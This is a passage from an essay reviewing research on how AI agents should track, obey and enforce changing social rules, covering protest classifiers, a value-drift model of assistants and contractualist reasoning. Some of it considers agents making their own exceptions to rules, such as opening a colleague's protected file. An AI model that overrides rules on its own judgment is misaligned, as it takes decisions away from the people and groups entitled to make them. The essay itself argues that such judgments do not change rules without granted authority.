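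The penalties remove part of the incentive to lie. An agent that falsely claims an emergency may escape its fine, so this claim needs careful checking. An agent that falsely claims to be protesting is still punished and gains only an entry in the reform log, though some agents would want that entry. The classifier treats an agent as a troll only if it gives no reason at all, so a troll that makes a plausible demand for reform and welcomes its fine would be logged as a protester.

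Sincere protesters can also end up in the wrong category. One who acts in secret, or who objects to being punished, counts as a case of direct disobedience. The institution might respond by improving its surveillance when it ought to be looking at the rule. (Whistleblowers often have good reason to stay anonymous, but the researchers leave them out of the model.)

Even a fairly accurate classifier could log more false protests than sincere ones if sincere protests are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 violators are sincere protesters, and the classifier accepts 90 per cent of them and 10 per cent of everybody else. The log would contain 45 sincere protests and 95 others. These figures are invented, because Slavkovik and colleagues ran no tests. They thought a toy system would teach them no more than analysing the concepts did. They also acknowledged that their design treats the institution as infallible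 and gives agents no way to contest a decision.

The reform log may not need to depend on motive, because the quality of an argument against a rule doesn't depend on whether a troll or a sincere protester makes it. An institution could log the arguments and count each one once, however many agents repeat it, which would also make the log harder to flood. Dell'Anna and colleagues' program goes further and doesn't use agents' reasons at all. If many taxis speed on empty roads and their journeys turn out well, the program treats this as evidence that the limit is too strict. Slavkovik and colleagues would class all these journeys as direct disobedience, which they don't consider a reason to change the rules.

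### Knowing, obeying and enforcing

Whether an agent should accept a change is a separate question from whether the change is valid. Hart held that a law could be valid and still be too wicked to obey.

"Accepting" a change can mean updating beliefs about what the group now punishes, changing one's own conduct, or starting to punish others under the new rule. An agent can do some of these without the others. A visitor may know that a town has banned a religious garment, keep wearing it and pay the fine. Another may obey the ban but refuse to report anyone.

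An agent has little reason not to update its beliefs when a rule changes. Even if it disapproves of the new rule, it needs to know what the rule is, at least to predict how others will behave or to object accurately. The dispute is about whether the agent must also obey and enforce the rule.

### The case for keeping up

People who want agents to follow local rules usually start by arguing that rules help people coordinate, because everyone who knows the rules can predict what others will do. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (Coggins and Steinert, 2023) summarises this view before criticising it. A companion robot that responds cheerfully to a hospital patient's terrible news could hurt the patient, and a robot that spoke too loudly in a library would annoy everyone nearby. Supporters conclude that robots need some way to learn what is appropriate in each setting.

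Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell argue for normative competence partly on the grounds that rules keep changing, as when the law began to require seat belts. Agents that couldn't adjust would make such changes harder.

Legitimacy is another reason for agents to obey new laws. Citizens disagree about values, and democratic procedures let them settle on rules anyway. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests taking explicit rules from these procedures for that reason. If a developer's agents obeyed only the new laws that the developer liked, the developer could in effect veto laws without any democratic authority to do so.

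Rules can also last longer than the conditions that made them useful. A sign that reserves a road for emergency vehicles has no purpose once the emergency is over. An agent that keeps following the old rule may do harm, even though the rule was good when the agent learned it.

### The objection that rules can be bad

Coggins and Steinert argue that much of the research on norm-following robots treats norms as good behaviour. People often follow norms they reject, and groups pick up and drop norms for arbitrary reasons. A norm is something people expect of one another, whether or not it does any good.

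One of their examples is a receptionist robot in western Europe. Its designers ask people in the service industry what receptionists expect of visitors, and the robot learns to politely ask visitors to remove anything that covers their face. Most visitors don't mind, but the request offends some Muslim women. Nobody meant any harm, but the designers consulted people who shared one set of customs, and the robot applies those customs to everyone.

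Letting experts choose only the good norms would raise a different problem, which Coggins and Steinert call paternalism. A robot that ignored any command containing a swear word would force its users to meet a standard somebody else had picked. Robots that stand in for doctors or employers could put more pressure on users, since people find it hard to refuse an authority. The argument is an objection to designers who block rule changes for the users' own good as well as to those who impose them.

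They also list pluralistic ignorance as a problem, in which people uphold a norm they privately reject because each believes the others support it. An agent that learned such a norm by watching people and then enforced it would look like another supporter, giving everyone else more reason to keep quiet.

Enforcement by machines could also make bad unwritten rules last longer. Such rules can fade when people stop punishing breaches, but agents that never stopped would keep them in force, and the group would then need a formal way to repeal them.

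### What it costs to hold on to old values

Giving an agent good values and making it resist change is an obvious safeguard, but Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to show its possible drawbacks. They model people and their personal assistants. The agents have no list of rules, so the changes are in people's values and the conditions around them.

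In the simplest version, a person holds values $V$, the assistant has a picture $M$ of those values, and $E$ stands for the values that would work best under present conditions. The person learns from experience at rate $w$, but the assistant also pulls them towards its picture of them, with strength $\alpha$. The assistant updates its picture at rate $\lambda$:

$$\dot V = w(E-V) + \alpha(M-V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V-M).$$

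Now let conditions drift at a steady speed $v$. After a while, all three move at that speed. The second equation then gives $V - M = v/\lambda$, so the assistant's picture is always somewhat out of date. Putting this into the first equation gives the person's own lag:

$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

At the paper's default settings of $w = 0.05$ and $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$, the person holds the values that suited conditions 40 steps ago. Without the assistant's pull, this lag would be 20 steps, and with a pull five times as strong, it would be 120. If the assistant updates faster, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and the default pull, the lag is only 24 steps.

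The lag can also slow change across society. In another version of the model, conditions depend partly on institutions, which follow what people already value. If institutions adjust to people as quickly as people adjust to conditions, change proceeds at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. That fraction falls to a third once everyone has an assistant with the default settings. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

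The proposed remedy is for the assistant to reduce its influence on its user and update faster when the user falls behind. In a simulation of a sudden shift, an assistant with a strong, fixed influence kept its user stuck with obsolete values, while an adaptive one reduced its influence. A real assistant couldn't measure $E$, though, and would need a substitute.

The model supports keeping up with change partly because it defines success as having values close to $E$, so anything that slows people's movement toward $E$ must make them worse off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't distinguish useful change from harmful change. If conditions rewarded people for abandoning human rights, doing so would count as adapting, and they note that a strong attachment to older values might then protect people. Their reply to the objection about harmful rules is therefore limited.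 It shows that resisting all change has a downside, but the model gives an agent no way to identify which changes to resist.

### Asking what everyone would agree to

Levine and colleagues are contractualists, who hold that a rule is justified if the people it affects would agree to it under fair conditions. Working that out for every decision would take too long, so people rely on rules that store the results of earlier agreements. Levine and colleagues want AI systems to do the same. An agent would normally follow the stored rule, but would reconsider what the people affected would agree to when circumstances were unusual or the stakes were high.

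In their example, a town bans loud noise after 10 p.m. On New Year's Eve, every neighbour within earshot has been invited to a party and has agreed to the noise. A police officer who doesn't know this would reasonably enforce the ban. An agent that knew about the agreement and understood that the ban exists to protect those neighbours could justify an exception.

The same test could apply to a new rule. An agent would check whether the people under the rule would accept it, and would be slow to adopt one that sacrificed some of them for the rest. One formula that Levine and colleagues suggest multiplies together each person's gain over having no agreement. Suppose that three people would gain 3 points each under one rule, while under another, two of them would gain 8 points each and the third nothing. The second rule has the higher total, 16 against 9, but the formula favors the first, whose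 product is 27 against 0.

That protection is limited. If the second rule gave the third person just 1 point, its product would be 64, well above the equal rule's. People who would be badly off without an agreement gain from almost any terms, so the formula can approve a lopsided rule. Levine and colleagues mention other versions of contractualism, including one under which a rule fails if anybody could reasonably reject it. The third person might well reject the lopsided rule on reasonable grounds.

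They also tested whether language models can reason this way. The test used 240 decisions that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague can't be reached. In half of them, breaking a familiar rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to apply the rules did badly on these cases, while models told to imagine a negotiation got nearly all of them right but wrote much longer answers. Models told to choose their own method fell in between.

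"Right" here means that the model's answer matched the researchers' labels, which were based on the same contractualist standard. The experiment shows that models can follow the method, but not that the colleague would be happy about the file. The neighbours at the party had actually agreed, whereas an agent that only predicts agreement can be wrong, and many copies of it would be wrong in the same way.

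Hart's distinction also applies here. If all the neighbours consent to a party, the police may have a good reason to overlook it, but the noise ban remains in force. The same is true if an agent only imagines their consent. In Slavkovik and colleagues' terms, the party is a violation with a waived sanction. An agent that concludes that a rule is out of date has a reason to request a revision, through a procedure like Morris-Martin and colleagues' if one exists. Its conclusion doesn't change the rule for anyone else unless the group has given it the power to make that change.

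### How quickly to start punishing

An agent that wrongly obeys a new rule mostly restricts itself, unless the rule requires it to harm others. Levine and colleagues think an agent should never let anyone steer it into doing severe or permanent harm. Wrongly enforcing a rule always harms someone else, which suggests that an agent should have stronger evidence before it starts punishing others than before it changes its own behaviour.

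Caution also has risks. In Hadfield and Weingast's market, the seller behaves only if both buyers will boycott. If one buyer is an agent that takes a month to check each new rule before enforcing it, the seller can ignore even good new rules for that month. How long the agent waits could depend on the sanction. Refusing to trade with somebody for one period does little lasting damage if the rule turns out to be void or unjust, so an agent could do this as soon as it had checked that the change was valid. Expelling somebody from the group is much harder to undo, so an agent would have reason to wait until the person had had a chance to contest it.
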